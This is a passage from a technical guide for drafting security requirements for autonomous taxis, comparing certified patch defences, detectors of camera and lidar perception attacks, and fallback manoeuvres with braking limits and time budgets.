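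*CrossCert* (2024) offers guarantees for both detecting an attack and recovering from it, meaning classifying correctly despite it. Its detector cross-checks two recovery methods. The usual benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a patch that covers 2 per cent of the picture. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures that the network labels correctly and for which the guarantee holds. CrossCert's certified accuracy is 64.8 per cent for detection and 41.2 per cent for recovery. The gap is 23.6 percentage points, but the two figures come from separate evaluations.

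Newer methods have raised both figures. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests the simple masking detector described above and the team's own method, HiCert, which also raises an alarm if the network's confidence falls below a threshold under any mask. This extends the guarantee to more pictures. For recovery, *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.4 per cent for PatchCURE, the best of the methods it compares. The underlying networks differ, but both label 81 to 83 per cent of clean pictures correctly.

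| Method (ImageNet, 2 per cent patch) | Guarantee | Certified accuracy | Certified, and no alarm on the clean picture | Alarms on correctly labelled clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | Recovery | 53.4% | 53.4% | None |
| Simple masking | Detection | 69.3% | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | Detection | 77.9% | 61.4% | 25.6% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | Detection | 82.0% | 42.4% | 48.6% |
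| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | Detection | 82.4% | 13.7% | 83.4% |

Detection leads recovery by 16 to 29 points in certified accuracy. The fourth column, like Tramèr's definition, excludes pictures that raise an alarm even when unaltered. On that measure, simple masking keeps its 16-point lead, but HiCert at a threshold of 0.8 falls behind recovery. Much of detection's apparent advantage therefore comes from alarms on clean pictures. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) also criticizes certified detection in general for resorting to its fallback too often.

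On German traffic signs, simple masking reaches a certified accuracy of 74.3 per cent. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports a best recovery figure of 60.0 per cent, with a slightly larger patch of 2.4 per cent. The same recovery method reached only 4.8 per cent before the network was trained on masked pictures. The gap depends heavily on training, so a rule based on today's gap could soon be out of date.

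These guarantees are narrower than a drafter might want. If a sign 75 cm wide fills the picture, a 2 per cent patch is a single square sticker about 11 cm wide. On the same scale, two recovery methods tested in the MRCert paper could not guarantee any picture against two patches of about 16 cm. The guarantees also cover only the labelling of pictures that someone has already selected. A taxi must first find the sign, and the guarantees do not cover an attack that stops it from doing so.

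Researchers running a test know the correct label and can count how many pictures the guarantee covers, but a taxi on the road does not know whether it covers the sign ahead. MRCert is designed to issue a certificate for each picture as it arrives, even if the picture already contains a sticker. With a 2 per cent patch, it certified the correct label for 24.8 per cent of successfully attacked pictures. A taxi could drive on when it has a certificate and fall back otherwise, but it would stop far too often, because MRCert certified the correct label for only 39.5 per cent of clean pictures at this patch size.

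### What changes on the road

The theory deals with one input, one answer and an attacker who can make any change up to a given size, whereas a taxi can use many images. At 50 km/h it covers the last 60 m before the sign in 4.3 seconds and takes about 43 images. If a detector had an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing the attack in each image, it would almost certainly notice it at least once. But the same sticker appears in every image, so a detector that misses it in one is likely to miss it in others.

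Gluch and Goldwasser note that larger batches of inputs make attacks harder, partly because a defender can easily spot repeated copies of one input. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a statistical test that reliably flagged sets of 10 to 100 inputs. The taxi would need one second to collect 10 images but 10 seconds to collect 100, and by then it would have passed the sign. The paper is also one of the 12 whose results Tramèr found implausible. Extra images also help a classifier, which can combine its labels over time. In principle, the proof still holds if one treats all 43 images as a single large input.

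Detection has a clearer advantage when the vehicle has several sensors. If an attacker can fool only one source, two independent sources are enough to raise an alarm, because they will disagree. The taxi needs a third to determine which is right. At the junction, the camera may report a speed limit where the map shows a stop sign, and the lidar cannot resolve the disagreement. The taxi can then detect that something is wrong but cannot determine what the sign says, since the road authority may have replaced it. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) similarly recommends adding inputs that are inherently harder to attack and a way to reject suspicious ones.

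Good physical detection need not imply good classification, because physical limits on the attacker weaken the link between the two tasks. A detector may be reliable only against changes that a person could make with stickers or light. Tramèr's search could then return an image that no physical attack could produce, and the detector might not be reliable on that image. But the same limits also help the classifier. Most of the sticker attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on real cars failed, so a detector would have added little protection to those cars.

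A vehicle can also slow down to gain time, which the theory does not include. At 25 km/h, the taxi would take about 86 images over the same 60 m instead of 43. After a rejection, it can therefore delay its decision, look again from closer up, and carry on if the sign becomes clear. The taxi may not need the label at all. If it cannot tell whether a sign shows 30 or 80, it can drive at 30 where traffic allows, although correctly classifying an 80 sign would let it go faster.

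### When the alternative is weaker, equal or stronger

The comparison depends on the attack and on what the taxi can do after the alarm. In the table, a requirement is stronger if it protects people more at the rates manufacturers can realistically achieve.

| Situation | Detect-and-fall-back compared with correct classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone plants a fake stop sign beside an open road | Weaker | The alarm may cause the stop that the attacker wants |
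| A stop sign has a small sticker or a scratch that the network could see through | Weaker | The taxi falls back where it could have driven on correctly |
| Stickers disguise a stop sign, and the taxi notices in time | Equal in safety | Both requirements lead to a stop, though the trip may take longer after an alarm |
| An adaptive attacker changes the whole camera image slightly, and no other source can check it | Roughly equal | Detection gains at most a factor of two in attack size, apart from computing time |
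| The attacker fools the camera, but one independent source remains correct | Stronger | A disagreement is enough for an alarm but not for a label |
| One sticker is too disruptive for the network to read the sign, and the taxi can slow down safely | Stronger | The taxi can respond safely without the right label |

The stronger cases all assume that the taxi can reach a safe state after the alarm. On a fast road with no shoulder, the taxi may have no good option even with a perfect detector.

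Following Chen and colleagues, a rule could require the correct label for alterations up to a stated size and allow a fallback only for larger ones. For example, the taxi would have to read a stop sign with one 5 cm sticker correctly, but could fall back to a safe stop if stickers covered a quarter of the sign.

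## Choosing a method of detection

An attack detector compares two pieces of information that should agree and raises an alarm when they do not. It may compare an image with ordinary images, an object's label with its movement, one sensor with another, a sensor with a map, or two recognition systems with each other. The detector misses any attack that leaves both pieces in agreement, so the choice of comparison largely determines which attacks a drafter can include in class A.

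Monitoring the vehicle's computers is not enough to detect attacks on its perception. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines in front of small test cars. The cars steered off course, but their processing time and frame rate stayed about the same.

Published false alarm rates are hard to compare because researchers use different units. Some count false alarms per frame (one reading of the sensors), and others count them per object that the vehicle follows over several frames. A rate of 5 per cent per frame is far worse than 5 per cent per object, since the taxi takes 36,000 images an hour but passes far fewer road users. None of the experiments described here gives a rate per drive or per hour.

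### Signs of manipulation in a single image

The simplest detectors measure an image property that attacks tend to change, such as sharpness, and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. They need only one camera and can flag an attack from a single image, but they miss any attack that doesn't change the chosen property.

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested several such detectors on images from the driving simulator CARLA. They altered the images in three ways:

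- Blur, which an attacker can cause with sound waves that disturb the camera's image stabiliser.
- Coloured stripes, which result from electromagnetic interference with the camera's circuits.
- Small changes to pixels that make a recognition network detect ghost objects. An attacker needs access to the digital image for this, so it is not a perception attack as defined earlier.

A standard measure of sharpness identified every blurred frame, but only 12 per cent of the frames with stripes and none of those with ghost objects. It also labelled about 10 per cent of the unaltered frames as attacked. A more elaborate statistical test also identified every blurred frame, but it labelled more than 99 per cent of the unaltered frames as attacked. The attackers in these tests had no knowledge of the detectors.

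Sharpness does not help detect a sticker, which can be as sharp as the sign around it. Some detectors instead look for a small area of the image that has too much influence on the label. One, Jujutsu, pastes the most influential area into pictures of other objects and treats it as malicious if those pictures then get the same label. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested Jujutsu on simulated patches and projections that disguised vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Jujutsu missed 79.8 per cent of the attacks, because many patterns that fooled the network on one object did not fool it on others.

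*Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes a detector that adds its own patches, with randomly varied patterns, to the image. Its three versions had F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.83 on 147 sequences in which an attack made cars look like pedestrians. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines missed attacks with false alarms, so a drafter cannot derive either rate from it. In traffic, graffiti, posters and reflections would probably cause many of the false alarms.

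### AD², a detector for distorted camera images

Sahu and colleagues also measured how the attacks affect driving. They ran the simulation in a closed loop at 20 steps a second, so the car's reaction to each image influenced what its cameras recorded next. Two end-to-end driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, drove a 1,130 m route through dense traffic. The attackers could not query these systems or see their parameters, and they disturbed only the cameras.

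The driving score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, reduced by a penalty for each violation. Hitting a pedestrian halves the score, for example, and running a stop sign reduces it by a fifth. Blur had the clearest effect:

| Frames with blur | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

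Transfuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65 per cent of the route when every frame was blurred. Blurring every 11th frame, about twice a second, still led to two collisions. Interfuser has an additional safety controller and usually lost less performance. But even without an attack, it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time after 74 per cent of the route, partly because it stopped needlessly.

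The other attacks had less regular effects. Severe interference in every frame stopped Transfuser almost immediately, but the same interference in every fourth frame did not lower its score. Sahu and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on whether the distortion covers something important at that moment. All the scores come from one route, so small differences between them mean little.

Their detector, also called AD², works in four steps:

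1. It takes the current images from three cameras with overlapping views, together with the three previous images.
2. A small network condenses each image into 64 numbers.
3. One module compares the three cameras, and another compares the two moments.
4. A final layer labels the current frame as normal or as one of the three attacks.

Sahu and colleagues trained AD² on 11,210 pairs of successive frames from one route and tested it on 4,450 pairs from another. It labelled every pair correctly, so it detected all the attacks and raised no false alarms. CyberDet, an earlier detector, was right in 98.1 per cent of cases and raised false alarms on 2.5 per cent of the normal frames. AD² takes 0.16 milliseconds per pair on a graphics processor, so it could raise an alarm before the next image arrives.

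The test included 1,780 normal frames. Even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as 0.17 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or about 60 false alarms an hour at the taxi's 10 frames a second. The test also used the same three attacks as the training, so it does not show how well AD² would detect a new one.

Sahu and colleagues state that their study "assumes attackers without knowledge of the detection mechanism". They tested AD² on recorded images, not while a car was driving, so they did not measure whether its alarms would have prevented any of the collisions. They suggest that an alarm could activate a backup controller that parks the car safely, but they leave this to future work.

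The example taxi has one camera, so it could use only AD²'s comparison between successive images, and the manufacturer would have to test that version separately. AD² may also miss stickers, because a sticker on a sign looks much the same to every camera and in every frame.

### Consistency over time

Other detectors follow an object for longer and check whether it moves as its label suggests. The best-documented example is PercepGuard, by Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*. It works as follows:

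1. The vehicle's recognition system labels an object and draws a box around it in each frame.
2. A second network receives only the position, height and width of the box over time and guesses the object's class from them.
3. If the guess differs from the label after at least five frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

If a patch makes the recognition network mistake a car for a pedestrian, the car still has a wide bounding box and keeps pace with traffic.

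Man and colleagues tested PercepGuard on real driving videos after digitally adding patches that made cars look like pedestrians. It raised a false alarm for 5 per cent of the objects it followed. It detected at least 99.6 per cent of attacks by people who did not know about it, but this fell to 85.7 per cent when the attackers knew about it and used the largest patches.

The researchers also displayed images on the back of a truck, using a mounted monitor or a projector, and followed the truck in another car. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. It missed two in which the truck displayed pictures of people, because both vehicles were moving at only 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian.

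Man and colleagues put the delay at 0.17 seconds, which is five frames at an assumed 30 frames a second. Their videos had only five frames a second, so the delay would be about a second at that rate. The taxi would need half a second, during which it would travel 7 m at 50 km/h.

PercepGuard's false alarm rate may be different in other traffic. When Yu and colleagues tested it on different data, it detected 95.9 per cent of the attacks but raised false alarms for 23.3 per cent of the objects. It often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles. Some objects also disappeared from individual frames, so they seemed to jump forward and move faster than they did.

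PercepGuard is poorly suited to detecting the attack on the stop sign with stickers. A stop sign and a speed-limit sign both stand still beside the road, and their bounding boxes grow and shift in the same way as the taxi approaches. If the stickers hide the sign from the detector completely, there is no box to check. PercepGuard could detect a picture of a stop sign on the back of a moving truck, but probably not a fake sign on a post.

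PercepGuard also misses attacks on the position of an object. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that shifts objects' bounding boxes slightly, so the vehicle wrongly predicts where another road user will go. The label remains correct, and PercepGuard raised an alarm in only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. The paper proposes checking whether the apparent movement is physically possible for a vehicle.

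Checking for consistency over time can also expose false lidar objects. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reports a detection success rate of 98 per cent and a recall of 91 per cent for fake cars, at 41 frames a second. It leaves attacks that last for several frames to later work, although an attacker may well need such an attack to stop a vehicle. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applies similar checks to false sensor data more generally. Sahu and colleagues point out that many consistency checks need bounding boxes or labels, which an end-to-end driving system may not provide.

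### Agreement between sensors

A sticker can keep the same appearance over time, but an attack on one sensor often contradicts another. Zhang (2022), in *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compares distances from a lidar with distances from a pair of cameras:

1. A network estimates the distance to each point from the small shift between the two camera images.
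2. The detector projects the lidar's measurements onto one of the images.
3. It compares the two at every point that the lidar measured, and counts a mismatch if the shifts differ by more than three pixels and more than 5 per cent.
4. It raises an alarm if the share of mismatched points exceeds a threshold.

Zhang used 1,000 sets of real sensor readings and simulated two kinds of attack: a bright spot of laser light in a camera image and a false object in the lidar data 6 to 10 m ahead. Zhang varied the attacks at random but did not design them to evade the detector. Zhang set the threshold so that 1 per cent of normal sets of readings would trigger a false alarm, and did not measure the false alarm rate on new roads. At that threshold, the detector caught 99.89 per cent of the attacks. The detector needs only one set of simultaneous readings, so it can raise an alarm within one frame, not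 counting computing time.

Comparing every point works much better than comparing recognised objects, which caught only 60 to 65 per cent of the same attacks. A bright spot may not cover any object, but it still disturbs the distance estimates. With a lidar and *n* cameras, where *n* is at least three, Zhang's method can also identify which sensors are under attack, up to a limit of *n* − 2.

The example taxi cannot use this method as it stands, because it has only one camera. Zhang notes that one of the best methods for estimating distance from a single camera has an error of about 9 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent for a pair. With the 5 per cent limit, ordinary errors could therefore cause many false alarms. The method also does not help with the stop sign, because stickers change how the sign looks but not how far away it is, so the camera and lidar distances still match.

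Attackers can also target several sensors at once. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that few examined systems that combine sensors. Examples from those few include attacks that use objects to disturb the camera, lidar and radar together, and attacks that place false lidar points to match the camera image. The review also lists the lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors as a research gap.

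*Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes an attack that combines an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false lidar signals, so that both sensors report the same non-existent object. A common lidar recognition network accepted the false object in 85.5 per cent of 400 simulated attacks. The paper supports the rest of the attack by analysis, and nobody had yet built the synchronised equipment for a road test. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat agreement between two sensors as proof that an object exists.

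### Agreement with physics and maps

A detector can check a sensor's data against physical laws, which does not require a second sensor. CARLO, a 2020 detector for fake lidar objects, relies on the fact that a laser beam cannot pass through a car. Attackers can usually inject only a limited number of false points, so a fake car has large gaps. CARLO raises an alarm if the beams passed through too much of the supposed car, or if too many points lie behind it, where a real car would have blocked the view.

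*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2022) lists related checks, such as whether an object has a "shadow" (an area behind it with no lidar points) and whether it has enough points for its distance. Real cars that are far away or half hidden also return few points, so they are likely to cause false alarms. None of these checks applies to a sticker on a real sign.

Speed is another useful physical check. Man and colleagues gave PercepGuard the vehicle's own speed and its speed relative to each object, then tested it in the CARLA simulator against patches that made vehicles look like pedestrians. It detected 99.4 per cent of the attacks, even though the attackers knew how the detector worked, and raised false alarms for about 8 per cent of the objects. Adding the speed data helped against attacks but left the false alarm rate in ordinary traffic unchanged.

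A map is more useful for road signs. The taxi determines its position, looks up which signs should be ahead and compares them with the camera's labels. If the map shows a stop sign and the camera reports a speed limit or no sign, the taxi raises an alarm. The same check reveals a planted sign that is not on the map.

The quality of a map check depends mostly on the map. Road works, new signs and knocked-down signs can cause false alarms, which are more common in some cities than in others. A manufacturer therefore has to measure the false alarm rate in the taxi's operational design domain (ODD) and repeat the measurement as the map ages. The check also needs an accurate position for the taxi, and an attacker may be able to falsify this with fake satellite signals.

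### A second recognition system

A vehicle can also run a second recognition system and raise an alarm when the two disagree. DetectorGuard, a design from 2021, uses a second network with a simpler task than the main one. This network determines whether a given part of the image contains an object, without identifying it. It examines the image in many small sections, so a patch can affect only a few of them. DetectorGuard raises an alarm if the second network finds an object where the main one has drawn no box.

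This design is suited to detecting attacks that hide objects, and it can guarantee an alarm for some images and patch sizes, much like certified detection. However, it raises no alarm when an attack makes the main network label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, because both networks still detect an object. It can also raise false alarms when the main network misses an object without any attack, or when the second network detects an object that isn't there.

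PhySense, a detector by Yu and colleagues, estimates an object's class from its size, texture, movement and interactions with other road users, and compares the result with the main system's label. Yu and colleagues tested it on two sets of real driving data and one from the CARLA simulator, using simulated patches and projections as the attacks. It detected more than 99 per cent of the attacks and raised false alarms for 0 to 5 per cent of the objects. It took 37 milliseconds on average, not counting the time needed to observe the object.

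The attacks in this test targeted the main recognition system, not PhySense. Yu and colleagues also left out objects that the main system had misread before the attack, so the results do not include alarms caused by ordinary recognition errors. PhySense most often confused cars with trucks, which may not matter much for safety. A rule could prevent such disagreements from raising an alarm.

PhySense covers five kinds of road user but no signs. For signs, Man and colleagues mention a method that checks whether the colour, text and shape fit the label. For example, a stop sign must have eight sides. If the taxi's main network classifies an octagonal sign as a speed limit, the taxi has good reason to raise an alarm, because stickers on the sign's face do not change its outline.

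Running several similar networks and checking whether they disagree is less convincing. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that a group of networks disagreed strongly about an altered stop sign as the vehicle approached it. But small changes in the height of the sun also had a large effect on their results, so an alarm based on disagreement might go off on many sunny evenings when there is no attack.

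### Attackers who know the detector

In their 2017 paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten detectors they examined. Many of the detectors relied on traces that the attacks of the time happened to leave. An adaptive attacker tries to fool the detector too, by looking for a change that produces the wrong label without leaving those traces. A detector's success against older attacks is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform once attackers know how it works.

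Having to evade a detector makes an attack somewhat less likely to succeed. When attackers tried to fool PercepGuard as well as the recognition network, the largest patches caused the wrong label in 87.6 per cent of cases, down from 92.9 per cent when they targeted the network alone. The attackers had to change the label and the shape of the box together, and a pattern that achieved one did not always achieve the other.

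More freedom for the attacker can outweigh this. Man and colleagues simulated a powerful projector that could alter everything in the image except the sky. PercepGuard then detected only 42 per cent of the attacks, but still detected 97 per cent in the version with speed data. The protection weakened when attackers could falsify other sensors too:

| Sensors under the attacker's control | Detection rate with speed data |
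|---|---|
| Camera | 99.4% |
| Camera and lidar | 97.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 85.3% |
| Camera, lidar and speed sensor | 72.7% |

PercepGuard performed worse when all three sensors were under attack than the version without speed data did when only the camera was, so an additional sensor helps only as long as its data remains reliable.

These attacks are difficult to carry out on a road. In the road tests, PercepGuard detected every patch designed to evade it, partly because the physical patches made the boxes less stable. Man and colleagues estimate that a monitor large enough for their most successful simulated patches would cost about $40,000. Sahu and colleagues argue that evading AD² would require very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns. But printed stickers cost almost nothing, and a detector that relies on attacks being expensive may offer little protection against them.

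Newer designs make evasion harder but not impossible. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) report in *VOGUES* that attackers who know the detector need changes 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on object tracking. Yu and colleagues describe PhySense as more resistant to adaptive attackers but "not bulletproof". AD² is more recent, but Sahu and colleagues did not test it against an adaptive attacker.

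The map check has an advantage here because an attacker can hide a stop sign only by making the camera's result differ from the map, which triggers the alarm. A better sticker cannot avoid this. The attacker would also have to falsify the taxi's position or the map, which is a different and probably harder attack.

### A combination for the example taxi

No single comparison covers all the attacks. The delays in the table are based on the taxi's rate of 10 frames a second and assume that a check needing several frames waits for five.

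| What the detector compares | Attacks covered | Sensors needed | Delay | Main source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An image with normal images | Blur, interference and some stickers | One camera, or three for the full AD² | About 0.1 s | Dirt, glare and posters |
| Labels with movement | Road users with the wrong label | One camera, ideally with a speed sensor | 0.5 s | Missing frames and unusual movement |
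| Distances from different sensors | Laser light in the camera and false lidar objects | A lidar and two cameras, or three cameras | About 0.1 s | Errors in estimated distances |
| Lidar objects with physical laws | False lidar objects | A lidar | About 0.1 s | Distant or half-hidden objects |
| Signs with a map | Hidden, altered and planted signs | A camera, a map and an accurate position | 0.5 s | Road works and outdated maps |
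| Two recognition systems | Hidden or mislabelled objects, depending on the second system | One camera | 0.1 to 0.5 s | Similar classes and low sun |

*Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a 2025 survey by Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, scores 30 defences on real-time use, adaptability to new threats, interpretability and use of resources. It has no separate criterion for false alarms, although these may determine whether a taxi service can use a detector. A taxi that ran every check and treated each disagreement as an alarm would accumulate false alarms from all of them. Requiring all the checks to agree before raising an alarm would miss most attacks, because each check covers different ones.

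For stop signs, the taxi should combine the map with a check of the sign's shape. Its lidar can help to distinguish an attack from an outdated map:

- If the map shows a stop sign and the lidar detects a plate in the right place, but the camera finds no sign in five successive frames, the taxi raises an alarm.
- If the camera reports a different sign on an octagonal plate, the taxi also raises an alarm, even if the map shows no sign there.
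- If the lidar has a clear view and detects no plate, the map may be out of date or someone may have removed the sign. The taxi should then follow the map and treat the junction as if the sign were still there, without recording an attack.

The first check would raise an alarm about 53 m before the sign if the taxi could otherwise have recognised it from 60 m. For other road users, the taxi can compare each label with the object's movement and the taxi's own speed, and it can check lidar objects for impossible gaps. A mismatch between label and movement should not trigger a stop by itself, because the false alarm rate is 5 to 8 per cent per object. The taxi could first check whether the lidar or radar supports the label.

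Class A could then cover "stickers, shadows and projected light that hide a mapped stop sign from the camera or change its label, including attacks by people who know the detector". The drafter should add that the attacker cannot falsify the map, the taxi's position or the lidar data. Disguised road users and false lidar objects need separate classes with their own detection rates, because the taxi uses different checks for them. Published rates come from other vehicles and mostly from simulated attacks, so the manufacturer would have to measure this combination's rates on the taxi.

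## Choosing the fallback and working out how much time it leaves

A map check alerts the example taxi about 53 m before a stop sign that stickers have hidden from its camera. The taxi can then respond in several ways, from ignoring one sensor to braking as hard as it can. A drafter who fills in blank S, the safer mode, should consider how much each response disrupts traffic and how much the taxi must still perceive correctly to carry it out.

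| Response | What the taxi does | What it still has to perceive |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the suspect sensor | Drives on with the map and the other sensors | Everything the ignored sensor supplied, from another source |
| Slow down and widen gaps | Lowers its speed and keeps further back | The lane, and the distance and speed of vehicles ahead |
| Ask a remote operator | Sends pictures and waits for an answer | Whatever it needs to drive or stand safely in the meantime |
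| Pull over | Leaves the lane and stops at the roadside | Free space, the kerb, cyclists, parked cars and traffic behind |
| Stop in lane | Brakes steadily and follows the lane | The course of the lane and any vehicles ahead |
| Brake hard | Brakes as strongly as the road allows | Very little ahead, but ideally the gap to the vehicle behind |

The responses range from mild to severe, and a milder one can require more perception than a more severe one. Pulling over disrupts traffic less than stopping in the lane, but it requires more perception than any other response. A taxi whose camera may be unreliable may therefore have to stop in the lane.

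Few vehicles can ignore a camera entirely, because the other sensors cannot detect the colour of a traffic light. But the taxi can disregard the camera's reading of this one sign and follow the map instead. It then stops at the line, gives way and drives on, as it would at a clean sign. If the map is out of date, the taxi makes one needless stop at a junction, which is much less serious than missing a real stop sign. This is probably the best fallback for mapped stop signs, as long as nothing suggests that the camera is wrong about other things too.

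A remote operator can help with signs, since stickers that fool a recognition network seldom fool a person. But if a laser has blinded the camera, the operator sees the same glare. Under the EU's proposed guidance for the UN rules, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the operator supports tactical decisions while the ADS keeps performing the entire driving task. Someone who has to open a picture and understand the scene is unlikely to answer within two seconds, so the taxi should slow down or stop before requesting help. A British paper of October 2026 in GlobalAutoRegs' collection raises the possibility of new requirements for an ADS that does not receive the expected remote support. Until such requirements exist, a drafter should require a safe stop whenever nobody answers, especially since attackers may try to overload the operators.

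The title of ISO 23793-1 names two types of stop, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. In an in-lane stop, the vehicle must follow its lane until it stands still. A straight stop is for a vehicle that can no longer follow its lane, and it works only where the road is nearly straight. If the taxi is 1.9 m wide and drives in the middle of a 3.5 m lane, it has 0.8 m on each side. Braking in a straight line over 24 m, it would leave the lane on any bend with a radius below about 360 m.

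### A simpler channel that can take over

A fallback fails if it depends on the sensor under attack. Suppose someone shines a laser into the taxi's camera and the taxi starts to pull over. If it uses the camera to find free space at the roadside, it may steer towards a cyclist it has not detected. A requirement should therefore name the sensors that an attacker in class A can influence, and the manufacturer should show that the fallback works without them.

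Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, built a channel of this kind for obstacles. They adapted an older idea from control engineering, in which a simple, reliable controller takes over from a more capable one that may fail. The "mission layer" is ordinary driving software, in this case Baidu's Apollo 5.0. The "safety layer" uses only the lidar and an algorithm based on geometry instead of a trained network. It works as follows:

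1. The algorithm examines the slope between neighbouring lidar points and separates the road surface from anything that rises out of it.
2. The safety layer compares these obstacles with the objects that the mission layer has reported.
3. If the mission layer has missed an obstacle, the safety layer calculates whether the vehicle and the obstacle could meet before the vehicle can stop.
4. If they could, it applies the emergency brake.

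The safety layer does not identify obstacles. Bansal and colleagues show mathematically that a vehicle can plan a collision-free route if it knows which space is occupied, whatever occupies it. Their survey of fatal crashes gives a practical reason not to classify obstacles. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, a perception system kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

Because the algorithm is simple, the researchers could calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the lidar to detect it reliably at each distance. They then derived the highest speed at which the vehicle can always stop in time:

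v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the deceleration, L the delay before braking and D the distance available for stopping. With a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 s and an obstacle 0.75 m high, the result is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. That speed implies a D of only about 21 m, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 m. The guarantee depends on the distance at which detection is certain, which can be much shorter than the sensor's rated range.

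The example taxi would narrowly miss this guarantee, because with the same lidar and a deceleration of 4 m/s², the formula gives a limit of 47 km/h. To qualify, the taxi could drive slightly slower, brake harder or use a better lidar. The assumed delay is optimistic, since the safety layer's computing steps took up to 48 milliseconds. At a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², however, allowing for this lowers the limit by only about 1 km/h.

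Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's vehicles. An obstacle posed a risk of collision in 7,565 cases, and an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels in the data and 10 to one vehicle that the algorithm had split into two, so they counted no missed obstacles.

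They also ran 2,400 simulations in which a car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 m/s from 10 to 100 m away. In a third of the runs, they deleted the obstacle from the mission layer's output. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the outcomes of these runs were identical to those of a car that braked from the first moment. Above that speed, the car with the deleted obstacle crashed more often.

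The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles, and fog shortens the distance over which it holds. The mathematical analysis covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road, not the later filtering. Bansal and colleagues left attacks out of scope, although the safety layer reacts to a missing obstacle in the same way whatever the cause. If an attacker fools only the camera, the lidar channel is unaffected. If the attacker adds false lidar points, the safety layer may brake for an object that does not exist. The researchers mention some extra braking in a run without faults, but they give no rate of false braking.

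The safety layer cannot read signs either. If stickers hide a stop sign, the layer would intervene only once another vehicle was on a collision course. For signs, the map can serve as the simpler channel, because looking up a position in a list is easy to analyse. A taxi could use the map to decide whether to stop and the lidar to avoid hitting anything on the way.

### Rules for carrying out the manoeuvre

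A taxi that follows the map to the stop line and drives on has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM). If it has to give up the trip, point 5 of Annex II to the European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 applies:

- The vehicle slows to a standstill with the aim of demanding no more than 4.0 m/s². It may brake harder after a severe failure of the ADS or the vehicle.
- It stops in the safest possible place, taking into account the surrounding traffic and the road infrastructure.
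- It signals its intention to its occupants and to other road users, for example with hazard lights.
- It leaves the minimal risk condition (MRC) only after self-checks, an on-board operator or a remote operator have confirmed that the cause of the manoeuvre is no longer present.

The 4 m/s² limit is an aim, so exceeding it does not automatically break the rule. But an altered sign is hardly a severe failure of the vehicle, so a drafter should plan for braking at no more than 4 m/s². A separate rule on emergency operation still lets the taxi brake harder to avoid a collision, for instance if a car crosses its path.

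For vehicles that carry standing or unrestrained passengers, the EU sets a stricter limit of 2.4 m/s² where no specific traffic rules apply, and the acceleration may change no faster than 5 m/s³. These vehicles may also exceed the limits in an emergency. It is debatable whether a suspicious sign counts as an emergency, so the manufacturer of a driverless shuttle bus should ask the approval authority before relying on this exception.

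The UN rules may include a similar figure. A May 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would set the deceleration at 4 m/s² in a table on fallback to a mitigated risk condition.

"Safest possible place" is harder to apply than a number. It surely excludes the middle of a junction if the taxi can stop before it, but the regulation does not rank a live lane against a narrow shoulder. During a perception attack, the phrase should mean the safest place the taxi can find with the sensors it can still rely on. Reporting rules may not reveal bad choices of stopping place. In April 2026, the engineering association SAE pointed out that the UN text neither defines an unsafe place nor requires a report when a vehicle reaches a mitigated risk condition in one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs reports that the British paper of September 2026 on mitigated risk conditions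 also treats how to define them and assess their risk as open questions.

A drafter can remove some of this uncertainty by listing places where a stop does not count as reaching state S, such as junctions, level crossings and pedestrian crossings. The taxi's map contains these places, so the taxi can avoid stopping in them without relying on its camera.

### The time budget

A vehicle that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If it can first see the sign from a distance d, the time left before it has to brake is

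t = (d − v²/(2a)) / v

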